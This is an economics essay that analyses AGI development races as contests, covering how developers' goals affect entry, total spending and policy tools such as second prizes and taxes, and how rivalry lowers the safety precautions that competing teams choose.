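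Profit maximisers can also keep one another out when there are more than two of them. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, solve a contest between unequal players with constant unit costs and no difficulty term. Both players always take part when there are only two, but with three, the weakest stays out if its unit cost divided by the value it puts on the prize is at least the sum of the other two players' ratios.

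In Naudé and Dimitri's terms, that ratio is c ÷ a, which is 1/9 for the stronger developer in the example and 1/7 for the weaker one. A third profit maximiser with the same unit cost would stay out if its a were about 0.20 or lower when b is zero, or about 0.24 or lower when b is 1.

The next table uses five developers whose values of a are 0.45, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. All have b = 1 and c = 0.05, and at most one is a win maximiser.

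| Developer that wants to win | Number that enter | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4.2 |
| The third strongest | 3 | 5 |
| The second strongest | 2 | 6 |
| The strongest | 1 | 8 |

A win maximiser that can afford to enter raises total spending to its own coefficient, so no developer with a lower coefficient can break even. Stronger profit maximisers remain, although they may buy less. If only the fourth or fifth strongest developer wanted to win, nothing would change, because the three strongest already spend more than either could afford to match. Knowing which developers want to win, as well as how many do, therefore helps predict how many enter.

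### Moving first

Both propositions assume that the developers choose at the same time, which matters a great deal to a profit maximiser with a determined but weaker rival. In the third row of the table with two developers, the stronger one expects a profit of only about 0.022. If it could commit to its spending first, perhaps by signing data centre contracts that it could not cancel, it would buy 6 units. The weaker developer could no longer break even and would stay out, and the stronger one would expect a profit of about 0.086. Total spending would still be 6 units.

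A weaker rival that wanted profit would be less of a threat. The stronger developer would do best to commit to about 3.4 units and let the rival buy about 1.2, for an expected profit of about 0.106, compared with 0.100 when they choose at the same time. Keeping the rival out would still take six units and would leave the stronger developer with only 0.086. So when the stronger developer can move first, the weaker one's goal does affect entry, and it can be kept out because it wants to win.

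A stronger developer that cared a little about winning as well as profit might buy the extra research without any formal commitment, and earn more as a result. *Profit Versus Win Maximization in a League* (Arrondel, Duhautois and Laslier, 2025) finds a similar paradox in a simple model of European football, where clubs that care about sporting performance as well as profit make more profit than clubs that care only about profit. The result covers clubs already in a league, so it does not show that such clubs keep others out.

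AI companies can announce large investments before making them, but they can also cancel or delay them. They make many decisions over several years. Neither the version in which developers choose at the same time nor the one in which the stronger developer moves first captures this well. A profit-seeking leader leaves more room for a rival if the rival doubts that the leader will carry out its plans.

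### Developers with a budget

Proposition 1 depends mainly on the break-even constraint. Suppose instead that each developer wants to win and has a fixed budget. Spending more always raises its chance of winning, whatever its rivals do, so it spends its entire budget. Every developer with funding therefore enters, and none can deter another with the same goal.

If the two developers in the example each had a budget of 0.40, each would buy eight units. Total spending would be 16 units, twice as much as in the race with one break-even win maximiser. The stronger developer would have a 0.21 chance of winning and an expected loss of about 0.19, while the weaker one would have a 0.16 chance and an expected loss of about 0.24. With three more developers on the same budget, total spending would be 40 units.

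Some contest theorists already treat money as a limit on spending rather than something a contestant wants to keep. *Budget-Constrained Multi-Battle Contests* (2016) studies players who spend a budget over a series of battles and want to finish with the highest total value from the battles they win. Most of the earlier models it reviews subtract spending from the value of victory, which assumes a player can compare the two.

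*Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2025) uses developers of large language models as an example of contestants with limited budgets, because they have to divide their funds among computing power, data and staff. The players in its model still try to maximize the value of what they win minus what they spend. The paper contrasts them with the players in Dulleck and colleagues (2006), who try to maximize their chance of winning and have to stay within their budget only on average.

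In this model, a budgeted developer can deter others from entering even though it cannot be deterred itself. Suppose the weaker developer has a budget of 0.40 and the stronger one has to break even. The weaker one buys eight units, which uses up the stronger one's entire limit, so the stronger one stays out whether it wants to win or to make a profit. The weaker one has a 0.31 chance of success and expects to lose about 0.09. Patient backers can therefore make the developer with worse technology the only one in the race.

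The weaker developer can enter even if its backers are much less generous than that. If they accept an expected loss of 0.01, a hundredth of the prize, it can buy 0.9 units against a stronger rival that wants to win but has to break even, which gives it a 0.035 chance of winning. Naudé and Dimitri's result that only one developer enters therefore holds only if backers accept no expected loss. If backers accept small losses, a better description would be one large developer and several small ones.

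An outsider should still be careful about inferring that a developer is a win maximiser from heavy spending out of a fixed pool. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. These firms race because of competition, not because they are willing to sacrifice profit to win.

In practice, a budget may depend on expected profit. Investors can refuse further funding if they stop expecting a company to repay them, and a parent company can redirect money to another project. The break-even model fits better when backers reconsider often and judge the project by its expected return, while the budget model fits better when a government or wealthy owner has committed the money and values winning for its own sake.

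### Small advantages and rising costs

Proposition 1 is also very sensitive to small differences between developers. Suppose two identical win maximisers each have a coefficient of 8. Any division of eight units between them is then an equilibrium, so they could buy four each, or one could buy all eight. The model determines total spending but not how many developers enter, and the same is true with a hundred tied developers.

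If one of them finds chips that are 0.1% cheaper, its coefficient rises to about 8.01 and it takes the entire race. It seems implausible that so small an advantage could matter so much, because developers do not know one another's technology and costs that precisely, and each could reasonably believe it was ahead. Naudé and Dimitri's model leaves out this uncertainty. If developers maximised profit instead, a small change in costs would only slightly change how much each bought.

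The sharp result also depends on a constant unit cost, which is a special case. Under the usual assumptions about costs in contests, listed in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024), the cost of each further unit can stay the same or rise. If it fell instead, the contest might have no equilibrium in which each player chooses a definite amount.

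Suppose a developer's total cost rises with the square of the number of units it buys, and the stronger developer would still buy eight units on its own. Both developers' first units are then very cheap. When both want to win, the stronger developer buys about 6.1 units and the weaker one about 4.7. Both break even, so neither drives the other out.

A milder increase in costs may not be enough to let the weaker developer in. If the first unit costs about 0.04 and the cost rises to about 0.06 by the eighth, the stronger developer still stops at eight and the weaker one still stays out, because its first unit would bring in only 0.039. Entry depends mainly on the cost of starting, so making small experiments cheap could bring in many more developers than making the largest training runs cheap.

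Costs in AI may rise steeply. In Gan's model of frontier labs, quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of research, so the cost of research rises with the square of its pace. If a developer's chance of winning depends on that pace, this is the case in which both developers enter. But a company that already has large data centres may pay less than a newcomer for each additional unit of computing, which would favour exclusion.

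A model of a sports league gives a less extreme version of Proposition 1. In *Transforming talent into performance*, Henriques Pereira and Lang (2025) model a league of two clubs that may differ in market size and in how well they turn talent into results. They compare profit-maximising clubs with win-maximising clubs, which buy as much talent as their revenue allows. By their formulas, two profit-maximising clubs always both buy talent, while two win-maximising clubs both buy talent as long as neither club's combined advantage in market size and efficiency reaches two to one.

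If two equally efficient clubs want to win and one has a market 50% larger, it wins about 80% of the time. If both want profit, it wins only about 55% of the time. The smaller club stays active even when both want to win, because each additional win brings in less revenue than the last. As the larger club wins more, its revenue per win falls until it is no higher than the smaller club's. In Naudé and Dimitri's race, each extra percentage point of the chance of winning is worth as much as the last. If a small AI developer could earn a relatively good return from a small share of the market, a slightly stronger rival might not be able to drive it out.

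### How many teams an AGI race would have

In *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, Naudé and Dimitri infer from the difficulty of building AGI that a race for it is unlikely ever to have very many teams. They cite patent data from Webb and colleagues (2018), who found that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in fields such as machine learning. They acknowledge that these figures leave out Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, and put the number of serious contenders at no more than about half a dozen. They call this conclusion positive because they expect that more teams would make it harder to keep AGI aligned with human welfare.

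The number of developers trying to build AGI may well be small, but Proposition 1 doesn't explain well why there are half a dozen rather than one. It predicts a single entrant unless several developers have exactly the same coefficient, yet several companies are pursuing AGI at once. Patent applications are also an imperfect guide to who is trying to build AGI, since a company can patent narrow products or keep its most general research secret.

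If every win maximiser has the same b, a higher b lowers all their coefficients by the same amount and leaves the strongest developer in first place. One developer therefore enters whether AGI is easy or hard to build, unless the research is so hard that nobody can break even.

Difficulty reduces the number of entrants when developers want profit and differ in strength. In the field of five developers above, three profit maximisers enter when b is 1 but only two enter when b is 4. Identical profit maximisers would all enter in either case if they could start with a tiny amount of research. But if each has to pay 0.01 to enter, with a = 0.45 and c = 0.05, five of them can cover that cost when b is 1 and only three can when b is 4.

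The argument that few developers will enter is therefore stronger for developers that want profit than for the break-even win maximisers whom Naudé and Dimitri assume, as long as entry is expensive or the developers are unequal. If win maximisers have backers who will accept losses, the number of entrants depends on how many backers will fund them. In that version of the model, a harder problem lowers everyone's chance of success but does not keep anyone out.

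## How goals and prizes decide how much is spent

Goals also determine how much developers in the race spend in total, relative to the value of the prize. This is easiest to see in the simplest contest, where the developers are equally strong, one of them is certain to win, and each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

### Equal competitors for one prize

If n equal profit maximisers compete for a prize V, the earlier best-response formula, with y as the combined spending of the n − 1 rivals, gives each one's spending as

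x = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

Together the n developers spend V × (n − 1) ÷ n, where V is the value of the prize. That is half the prize for two developers and 90% of it for ten. Leininger, in *Is it really overdissipation?*, points out that a finite number of players who each choose a definite amount to spend can't together spend the full value of the prize in a Nash equilibrium. Here each developer expects a profit of V ÷ n².

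A developer that maximises relative profit acts as though the prize were n ÷ (n − 1) times as large. Multiplying the total above by that factor gives V, so these developers together spend as much as the prize is worth, however many of them there are. With the sensitivity parameter τ included, the total becomes τ × V, which exceeds the prize whenever τ is above 1. *Evolutionary Rent-Seeking* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2001) calls its version of this result an "overdissipation law".

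Win maximisers that must break even also spend the whole prize, because they keep spending until the average return per unit falls to the unit's cost. How they split the total is undetermined, as it is for tied developers in Naudé and Dimitri's model, whereas relative-profit maximisers split it equally.

The table shows total spending for a prize of 100. In the last column, each developer also loses 50 if a rival wins.

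| Developers | Profit | Relative profit, or winning while breaking even | Profit and fear of a rival's victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 135 |

When developers aim to win rather than to make a profit, spending doubles if there are two of them but rises only 11% if there are ten. Goals therefore affect spending most when there are few developers, because a large group of profit maximisers already spends nearly as much as it would if it aimed to win.

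In this table, only fearful developers spend more than the prize. With five of them, each expects to be 44 worse off than with no race, but one that dropped out would be 50 worse off because another developer would certainly win. A developer that wanted public benefit would spend almost nothing if the public would benefit equally whoever won.

Spending more than the prize is harder to explain when developers have nothing to fear from staying out. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, argues that imitation is unlikely to lead contestants to spend this much, because doing so can violate individual rationality. A contestant that expects a loss could spend nothing. This objection is reasonable when τ is above 1, although people in experiments often overspend too. It is weaker at τ = 1, where relative-profit maximisers expect to break even.

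### When entry has a cost

In the earlier example, four profit maximisers entered when the entry cost was 5. If the cost is 4, five enter, since each expects a profit of exactly 4 before subtracting the entry cost. Each spends 16 on top of that cost.

The five spend 80 on the race and 20 on getting into it, which adds up to the whole prize. More generally, if F is the entry cost and the number of entrants comes out whole,

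entrants = √(V ÷ F)

total entry costs = √(V × F)

race spending = V − √(V × F)

Free entry thus leaves profit maximisers with no more expected profit than win maximisers. The entry cost determines how spending is split between entry and the race itself. At a cost of 25, two developers enter and half of all spending goes on the race. At a cost of 1, ten enter and the race's share rises to 90%.

Suppose instead that everyone expects entrants to compete for relative profit. Two developers would spend 50 each, leaving nothing to cover the entry cost, so a developer that must break even won't enter if a rival is already there. The developer already there then faces no competition and needs to spend hardly anything.

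Win maximisers are a less clear-cut case. If they include the entry cost when checking whether they break even, two of them could spend 46 each and still do so. But if one raises its spending to 48, the other can afford only 43.6, which allows the first to spend 48.8, and so on until one has to leave.

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) examines why some industries have so few firms. Its central idea is that fewer firms enter a market when they expect tougher competition after entry. In his simplest example of competition in quantities, profit per firm also falls with the square of the number of firms, so a market of size 100 with a set-up cost of 4 would support five. If the firms competed on price instead, a second entrant would drive the price down to cost and neither firm could recover its set-up cost. Only one firm would therefore enter, and it would charge a monopoly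 price. Someone who counted firms would call that market uncompetitive, even though it has only one firm because competition between two would be so tough.

The relation no longer holds if investors cover losses, just as it didn't hold for developers with a budget. Relative-profit maximisers spend 100 in total on the race however many of them enter, so backers only have to accept an expected loss of 4 per entrant, which is the cost of entry. Ten developers would spend 100 on the race and 40 on entry.

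It also weakens if a developer uses relative profit to decide whether to enter, as it does once inside. Staying out would leave a lone rival with a profit of 96, while joining would leave both with a loss of 4, so a developer that cares only about relative profit joins. A third would stay out, because its profit of zero would already be better than the other two's losses. *The Dark Side of the Force*, which applies evolutionary reasoning to contests with costly entry, reports that players are more likely to enter than in a Nash equilibrium and profit less from entering.

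### Paying up front or along the way

In the contests described so far, each profit maximiser spends less as the number of competitors rises beyond two. Research on patent races shows that this result depends partly on when firms pay for their research.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, has each firm make a single payment at the start. The payment buys a discovery rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the firm succeeds if nobody has done so yet. The first to succeed takes the prize. If a firm has a discovery rate of h, its rivals' rates add up to k and the interest rate is r, its expected winnings are worth

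V × h ÷ (r + k + h)

in today's money. This has the same form as Naudé and Dimitri's formula, with the interest rate in place of the difficulty b. Waiting reduces the value of the prize in the same way that difficulty reduces the chance of getting it. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, study this kind of link between contests and patent races.

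In 1980, Lee and Wilde changed the timing of the payments so that firms pay a running cost until one of them succeeds, as well as any fixed cost of entry. The example below uses the same technology for both models. The prize is 100, interest is 10% a year, and a firm's discovery rate per year is 0.1 times the square root of its spending, so quadrupling its spending doubles its rate.

| Firms | Each pays up front | Expected months to discovery | Each pays per year | Expected months to discovery |
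|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 22.5 | 2.5 |

When firms pay up front, more rivals lower each firm's chance of winning but not the cost of its research, so each firm buys less research. Discovery still comes sooner because there are more firms. Loury's result applies only once there are at least two firms. In this example, a firm with no rival spends 9.3, and it spends more when the first rival arrives.

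When firms pay as the race goes on, the winner gains the prize of 100 but gives up the value of its place in the race. That place is worth about 28 with two firms, so winning adds about 72. With ten firms it is worth only about 5, so winning adds about 95. Each firm therefore has more reason to finish quickly when it has more rivals. All firms also stop paying once any one of them succeeds.

A firm that spends faster can still spend less in total. When firms pay as the race goes on, each firm expects to spend about 18 in a race between two, but only about 4.7 in a race between ten, where each spends faster but the race is much shorter. Adding rivals therefore increases each firm's effort if effort means the rate of spending, but not if it means total spending.

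AI developers do some of both, committing to data centres years ahead and paying for staff, electricity and rented computing as they go. If these models apply to AI, another rival could lead a developer to build less but use what it has more intensively.

Firms in both models choose their level of spending once. Reinganum calls such models static and argues that firms should be able to adjust as uncertainty resolves. In Liu (2023), *Hail Mary Pass*, two contestants watch each other's progress and can drop out at any time. The one behind takes gambles that might let it catch up, however poor their average return, and quits if it falls too far back. The larger the prize is relative to running costs, the further behind a contestant can fall before it quits. A more valuable AGI could therefore keep struggling developers in the race for longer, as well as attracting new ones.

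### Too many entrants

Loury identifies two ways in which a patent race wastes resources. For any given number of firms, each invests more than would be best for all of them together, because it ignores how its research reduces its rivals' chances. Too many firms also enter. If returns to research diminish from the first unit, profit stays above zero however many firms enter, so there is no limit to entry. If research is more efficient on a somewhat larger scale, a finite number of firms enter, until no profit is left, and each operates below its most efficient size.

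An entry cost of 4 has a similar effect in the example above. Twelve firms enter when they pay for research up front, and each spends about 3.7. If the prize were the discovery's whole value to society, two firms spending 4 each would be best. They would take two and a half years on average to make the discovery, instead of about five months, but the gain after all costs would be 64 instead of about 4.

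Each of the twelve firms does slightly less research than each of the two would, but the industry as a whole does far too much, so the size of a typical research programme would not reveal the problem. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* describes the same possibility when firms can discover different things, and attributes it to excessive entry.

When firms pay as they go, as in Lee and Wilde's kind of race, too many still enter and each moves much too fast. With the same entry cost, twelve firms again enter, although three would be best. Each spends about 23 a year, ten times as much as each of the three would if they coordinated.

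These conclusions depend on the prize being worth as much to society as to the winner. IPdigIT's *Patent races* (2014) describes opposing forces, some pushing patent races toward too much research and others toward too little. In the up-front example, twelve firms would be the right number if society valued the discovery at 25 times the prize. Someone who expects AGI to bring enormous benefits that its developer cannot charge for might find that valuation plausible, though a risk of disaster would make it less so.

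Loury also assumes that doubling the number of equal firms doubles the rate of discovery. This overstates the benefit of an extra AI lab if several labs are trying the same ideas. In Müller and Upmann (2026), *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races*, entry becomes unattractive to a follower when research efforts are substitutes, which gives the first mover an advantage. Heavy duplication may by itself limit the number of entrants.

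### A second prize

A developer that fails to build the dominant AGI may still have something to sell. Naudé and Dimitri represent this with a second prize worth α, which is less than the main prize of 1. A developer's chance of getting only the second prize is

d × x ÷ (b + total spending)

where d is the highest that chance could be. The same research can lead to either prize, and both developers can win the second one. Expected profit is then

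(a + α × d) × x ÷ (b + total spending) − c × x

The second prize therefore has the same effect on spending as raising a to a + α × d. In the earlier example, the stronger developer had a = 0.45 and the weaker a = 0.35, with b = 1 and c = 0.05. Suppose the second prize is worth 0.2 and d is 0.5 for both developers. This adds 0.1 to each numerator, so their competition coefficients rise from 8 and 6 to 10 and 8. If both want to win, the stronger developer still enters alone, but it buys ten units instead of eight.

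Its chance of building AGI rises only from 0.40 to about 0.41, because the last units add very little. Naudé and Dimitri's formula gives 0.50 because it uses a + α × d as the maximum chance of building AGI, which treats part of the second prize's money value as a probability. Their claim that a second prize makes AGI more likely still holds after this correction, but the effect is much smaller.

They propose that governments offer second prizes for advanced AI that falls short of dominance. They expect this to increase investment, reduce the number of teams that can afford to compete, or both. In the model, a second prize does increase investment, but it doesn't reduce the number of teams, because one break-even win maximiser enters either way. A second prize can also start a race that nobody would otherwise join. If the strongest developer had a = 0.04, it would stay out without the second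 prize and buy 1.8 units with it.

When developers maximise profit, a second prize can lead more of them to enter the race. In the earlier example of five developers, the same second prize raises the number of entrants from three to four and total spending from 4.2 units to 5.7. Naudé and Dimitri also say, elsewhere in their paper, that a second prize brings in more competitors.

A large enough second prize might also change who leads. Suppose the prize is worth 0.8 and the weaker developer is better at making lesser products, with d = 0.65. The weaker developer's coefficient becomes 16.4, compared with 16 for the stronger developer, so the weaker one enters and the stronger one stays out. The chance of AGI is then about 0.33, which is lower than with no second prize. A government that wanted to draw effort away from AGI would therefore do better to offer prizes for work that requires different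 skills.

The best way to divide a prize between the winner and the loser also depends on the size of the organiser's fixed budget. Liu finds that giving everything to the winner is optimal only when this budget is small.

### A tax on the winner

A tax at rate t on the prize lowers the competition coefficient to

(1 − t) × a ÷ c − b

A 50% tax lowers the stronger developer's coefficient from 8 to 3.5 and the weaker one's from 6 to 2.5. If both want to win, the stronger developer still enters alone but buys only 3.5 units. Its spending falls by more than half, but the chance of AGI falls by only an eighth, from 0.40 to 0.35. Stopping this developer altogether would take a tax of about 89%.

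Naudé and Dimitri are right that a tax reduces the pay-off from AGI and discourages investment. They also say that their policies would raise the amount of research firms need to compete. A second prize does raise it, but a tax lowers it, because a rival has to match a leader that is now spending less. They say themselves that a tax is equivalent to a negative second prize, so the two proposals have opposite effects on spending.

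Under Proposition 1, the tax doesn't change the number of entrants unless it stops the race. The tax can change that number when developers want profit and have to pay to enter. In the contest for a prize of 100 with an entry cost of 4, a 50% tax reduces the number of profit maximisers from five to three and their race spending from 80 to about 33. Developers respond less to the tax when they fear a rival's victory. Two equal developers that would each lose 50 if the other won together spend 75 without the tax and 50 with it, a cut of only a third.

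Naudé and Dimitri would set the tax rate according to how unfriendly the AGI turned out to be, up to 100% for the worst kind. But the developers in their model choose only how much research to buy, so they cannot respond by making AGI safer. Suppose instead that a developer with no rivals can choose between an unsafe method with a = 0.45 and a safe one with a = 0.30, and the government taxes only unsafe AGI. A profit maximiser prefers the safe method once the tax exceeds a third. A win maximiser that must break even keeps the unsafe method until the tax reaches 75%, because it cares about the chance of success, not how much of the prize it keeps.

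Such a tax would also be difficult to collect. The government would have to judge the AGI's safety after somebody had built it, then take most of the gains from a developer that controlled a very powerful technology. Naudé and Dimitri raise the problem of tax havens and say that taxation would ultimately need global coordination. They think this may be less urgent in the short term because a few countries do most of the advanced research.

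### Public procurement

Naudé and Dimitri also want governments to buy AI innovation directly. As a customer, a government could require limits on an AI's autonomy, pay for complementary inventions and encourage developers to work together. They point to European Union rules that let public authorities form innovation partnerships with companies. They acknowledge that procurement on this scale would essentially nationalise AGI.

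These may be good reasons for procurement, but they don't come from the contest model, which has no buyer, no safety requirements and no way for developers to cooperate. The model does help predict how developers would respond to the money. The table shows how many units the stronger developer buys when it has no active rival.

| Policy | Profit maximiser | Win maximiser that must break even | Win maximiser with a budget of 0.40 |
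|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Second prize worth 0.2 | 2.3 | 10 | 8 |
| 50% tax on the winner | 1.1 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Grant of 0.10 without conditions | 2 | 10.2 | 10 |

A profit maximiser keeps an unconditional grant, because the grant doesn't change what another unit of research brings in, whereas a win maximiser spends all of it on the race. A procurement contract with a generous profit margin would have much the same effect as a grant, even if the contract were for something harmless. To avoid funding the race this way, the government could pay only for costs it had checked, or require the developer to limit its other research.

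It could also pay developers to stay out. The stronger developer expects a profit of 0.20 from racing alone, so if it wants profit, it would accept slightly more than that to stay out. The weaker developer would then have the race to itself and would want about 0.14 to leave too. Neither payment would work on a strict win maximiser, since dropping out would reduce its chance of winning to zero.

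## How rivalry lowers the safety each developer chooses

So far, developers have chosen how much research to buy. A developer can also get ahead by skipping precautions, which saves time but makes a disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. It was first published as a technical report and appeared in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016.

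### Capability, safety and enmity

In their model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum of μ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI, and only that team's level of safety, s, determines the risk of disaster. The AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

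The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is 0.1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by giving up a tenth of its safety. If μ is 5, a team that drops every precaution makes up only a fifth of that gap.

Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds a safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out teams with an enmity above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe AI.

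A team's enmity depends on its payoffs, so it can be high even if the team feels no hostility toward its rivals. A company that cares only about profit, and would earn nothing after either a disaster or a rival's victory, has an enmity of 1. If it also has an existing business that is worth as much as the prize and that only a disaster would destroy, its enmity is 0.5. A developer that wants public benefit and expects the same benefit whoever wins has an enmity of 0. A developer that maximises its profit relative to a single rival would have an enmity of 2, because a disaster leaves the two level, while the rival's victory leaves it behind by the full value of the prize.

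### What the teams know about one another

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this case when they wrote, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e ÷ μ. The cut also adds ε to the chance that the team's AI causes a disaster, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is ε ÷ n. The gain and loss are equal when

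s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A more capable team is more likely to win, so it has more to lose by being unsafe. It chooses

s = x ÷ (1 + e × (n − 1))

again up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins.

If every team's capability is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore choose

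s = Δ ÷ e

without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. The second team could win only with a safety level just below 0.3, and losing to the leader is already worth 0.3 to it.

### Changing the enmity and the number of teams

The table applies these formulas to races in which μ is 1. It shows the chance of a disaster before anyone's capability is drawn.

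| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50% chance of disaster. Halving their enmity to 0.5 removes the risk, but if three more teams then join with the same enmity of 0.5, the risk rises to 60%. The risk in this case depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.1 would also choose total safety.

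A team with zero enmity cares only about the chance that the winner's AI is safe. If every team is like this and chooses total safety, no team can gain by cutting its own safety, however many teams there are. Competitors therefore lower their safety both because they have rivals and because they care who wins.

Even very low enmity may not make the race safe if each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and μ at 1, the risk falls towards a third, not zero, as enmity approaches zero. The less capable team takes fewer precautions, so a team that barely minds losing still has a reason to stop a less careful rival from winning. Teams that want nearly the same thing may therefore keep their own safety low if they don't trust each other to be careful.

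Armstrong and colleagues compare races of two and five teams and find that more teams increase the danger when capabilities are public or when nobody knows them. When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can reduce the danger if μ is high enough. Only teams with low capability take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are more teams. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, where the chance of disaster is already at most about 5%.

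They also find that the race is always safest when no team knows its own capability or any other team's, a result they call surprising. To reduce enmity, they suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Mergers would also reduce the number of teams.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a contract that could reduce enmity. Under this clause, developers promise in advance to donate a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the winner donates half the prize, and its rivals value those donations as highly as their own victory, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.5. With two teams, public capabilities and μ at 1, this lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. The clause has no effect if the rivals think the donations are as bad as a disaster.

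Bova and colleagues find that firms often benefit from joining such a clause, especially when the race is dangerous. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. Their model also assumes that the winner can give away part of the prize. That assumption is reasonable when the prize is profit, but a donation would do little to reassure a government that fears a rival's military power.

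### When the race is less decisive

In a preliminary draft titled *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) question two assumptions behind these results. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with even a tiny lead in score is certain to win, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues study two teams whose scores affect their chances of winning but do not determine who wins.

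They find that the race is usually safer when small leads matter less, because a team gains less by cutting safety. In that case, making capabilities public can reduce the risk compared with each team knowing only its own. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard, although teams that learn they are close may still cut safety. The finding that information raises the risk therefore depends on small leads deciding the race. Greater enmity still raises the risk in every case they study.

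Risk also rises as the loser's precautions matter more, because losers tend to be weaker teams that took more risks, and because each team can rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, considers an extreme version in which every player gets a usable technology and the least careful player determines the risk. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger but may cross an unknown threshold and cause a catastrophe for everyone. If there is no catastrophe, a contest success function converts the players' strengths into their chances of winning. The parameter α has the same role as τ in the earlier contests.

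A player that is more careful than its least careful rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so every player that wants to win loosens its safety limits to match that rival's. The player that values winning most determines which limits can last, so one reckless developer can make nine cautious ones behave recklessly. Polborn mentions Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who at first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending mankind. A player with that view gains nothing by matching the others, but its restraint doesn't protect anyone.

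Even a small prize can lead to a large risk. Suppose winning is worth 0.1, surviving without winning is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1, which gives an enmity of about 0.09. Suppose also that the risk rises in proportion to how loose the limits are. If α is 3, the safest equilibrium for two players has a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. If α is 30, so that a slight advantage nearly decides the contest, the chance is 42%. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody has any limits.

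With ten players, these figures fall to about 3.4% and 34%. Polborn's formula gives lower figures, 2.6% and 21%, because it accounts only for what a player would gain from slightly looser limits. But at a risk of 21%, a player would gain from a larger change, loosening its limits by a tenth. Two rivals are still the most dangerous number in this example, as Polborn concludes, but ten are more dangerous than the formula implies.

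More competitors have opposite effects in the two models because the models differ in which players can cause the disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so its lack of precautions is less likely to do harm, but when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. In Polborn's model, a player that goes beyond its rivals' limits adds to the risk whether it wins or loses, and the extra strength is less likely to win the contest when there are more rivals. More competitors therefore weaken safety more if only the first AI is dangerous than if every developer's AI could cause a catastrophe.

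### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In their later 2026 paper, Polborn, Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda found that a race becomes riskier when more firms share a fixed pool of resources. In Polborn's earlier model, the only downside of restrictions is less strength in the contest, whereas in the joint paper safety uses up resources that could have gone to speed.

A simpler example shows why dividing the pool can favour speed. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If it wins, the probability that its AI is safe equals the share of its resources it spends on safety. Losing and disaster are both worth nothing to it. If the firm has one equal rival, increasing its speed by 1% raises its chance of winning by about 0.5% of its current level. With four equal rivals, the same increase raises it by about 0.8%, because the firm's own speed is a smaller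 part of the total.

In equilibrium, the share of resources that n such firms spend on speed is

(n − 1) ÷ (2n − 1)

When enmity is 1, two firms spend a third of the pool on speed, five spend 44% and ten spend 47%. When enmity is 0.5, five firms spend only 29%, less than two firms spend when enmity is 1.

This argument assumes a fixed pool of resources, which is reasonable when companies compete for the same chips and experienced researchers. The assumption no longer fits if each entrant brings new money and trains new staff, because the industry's total resources then grow with the number of firms.

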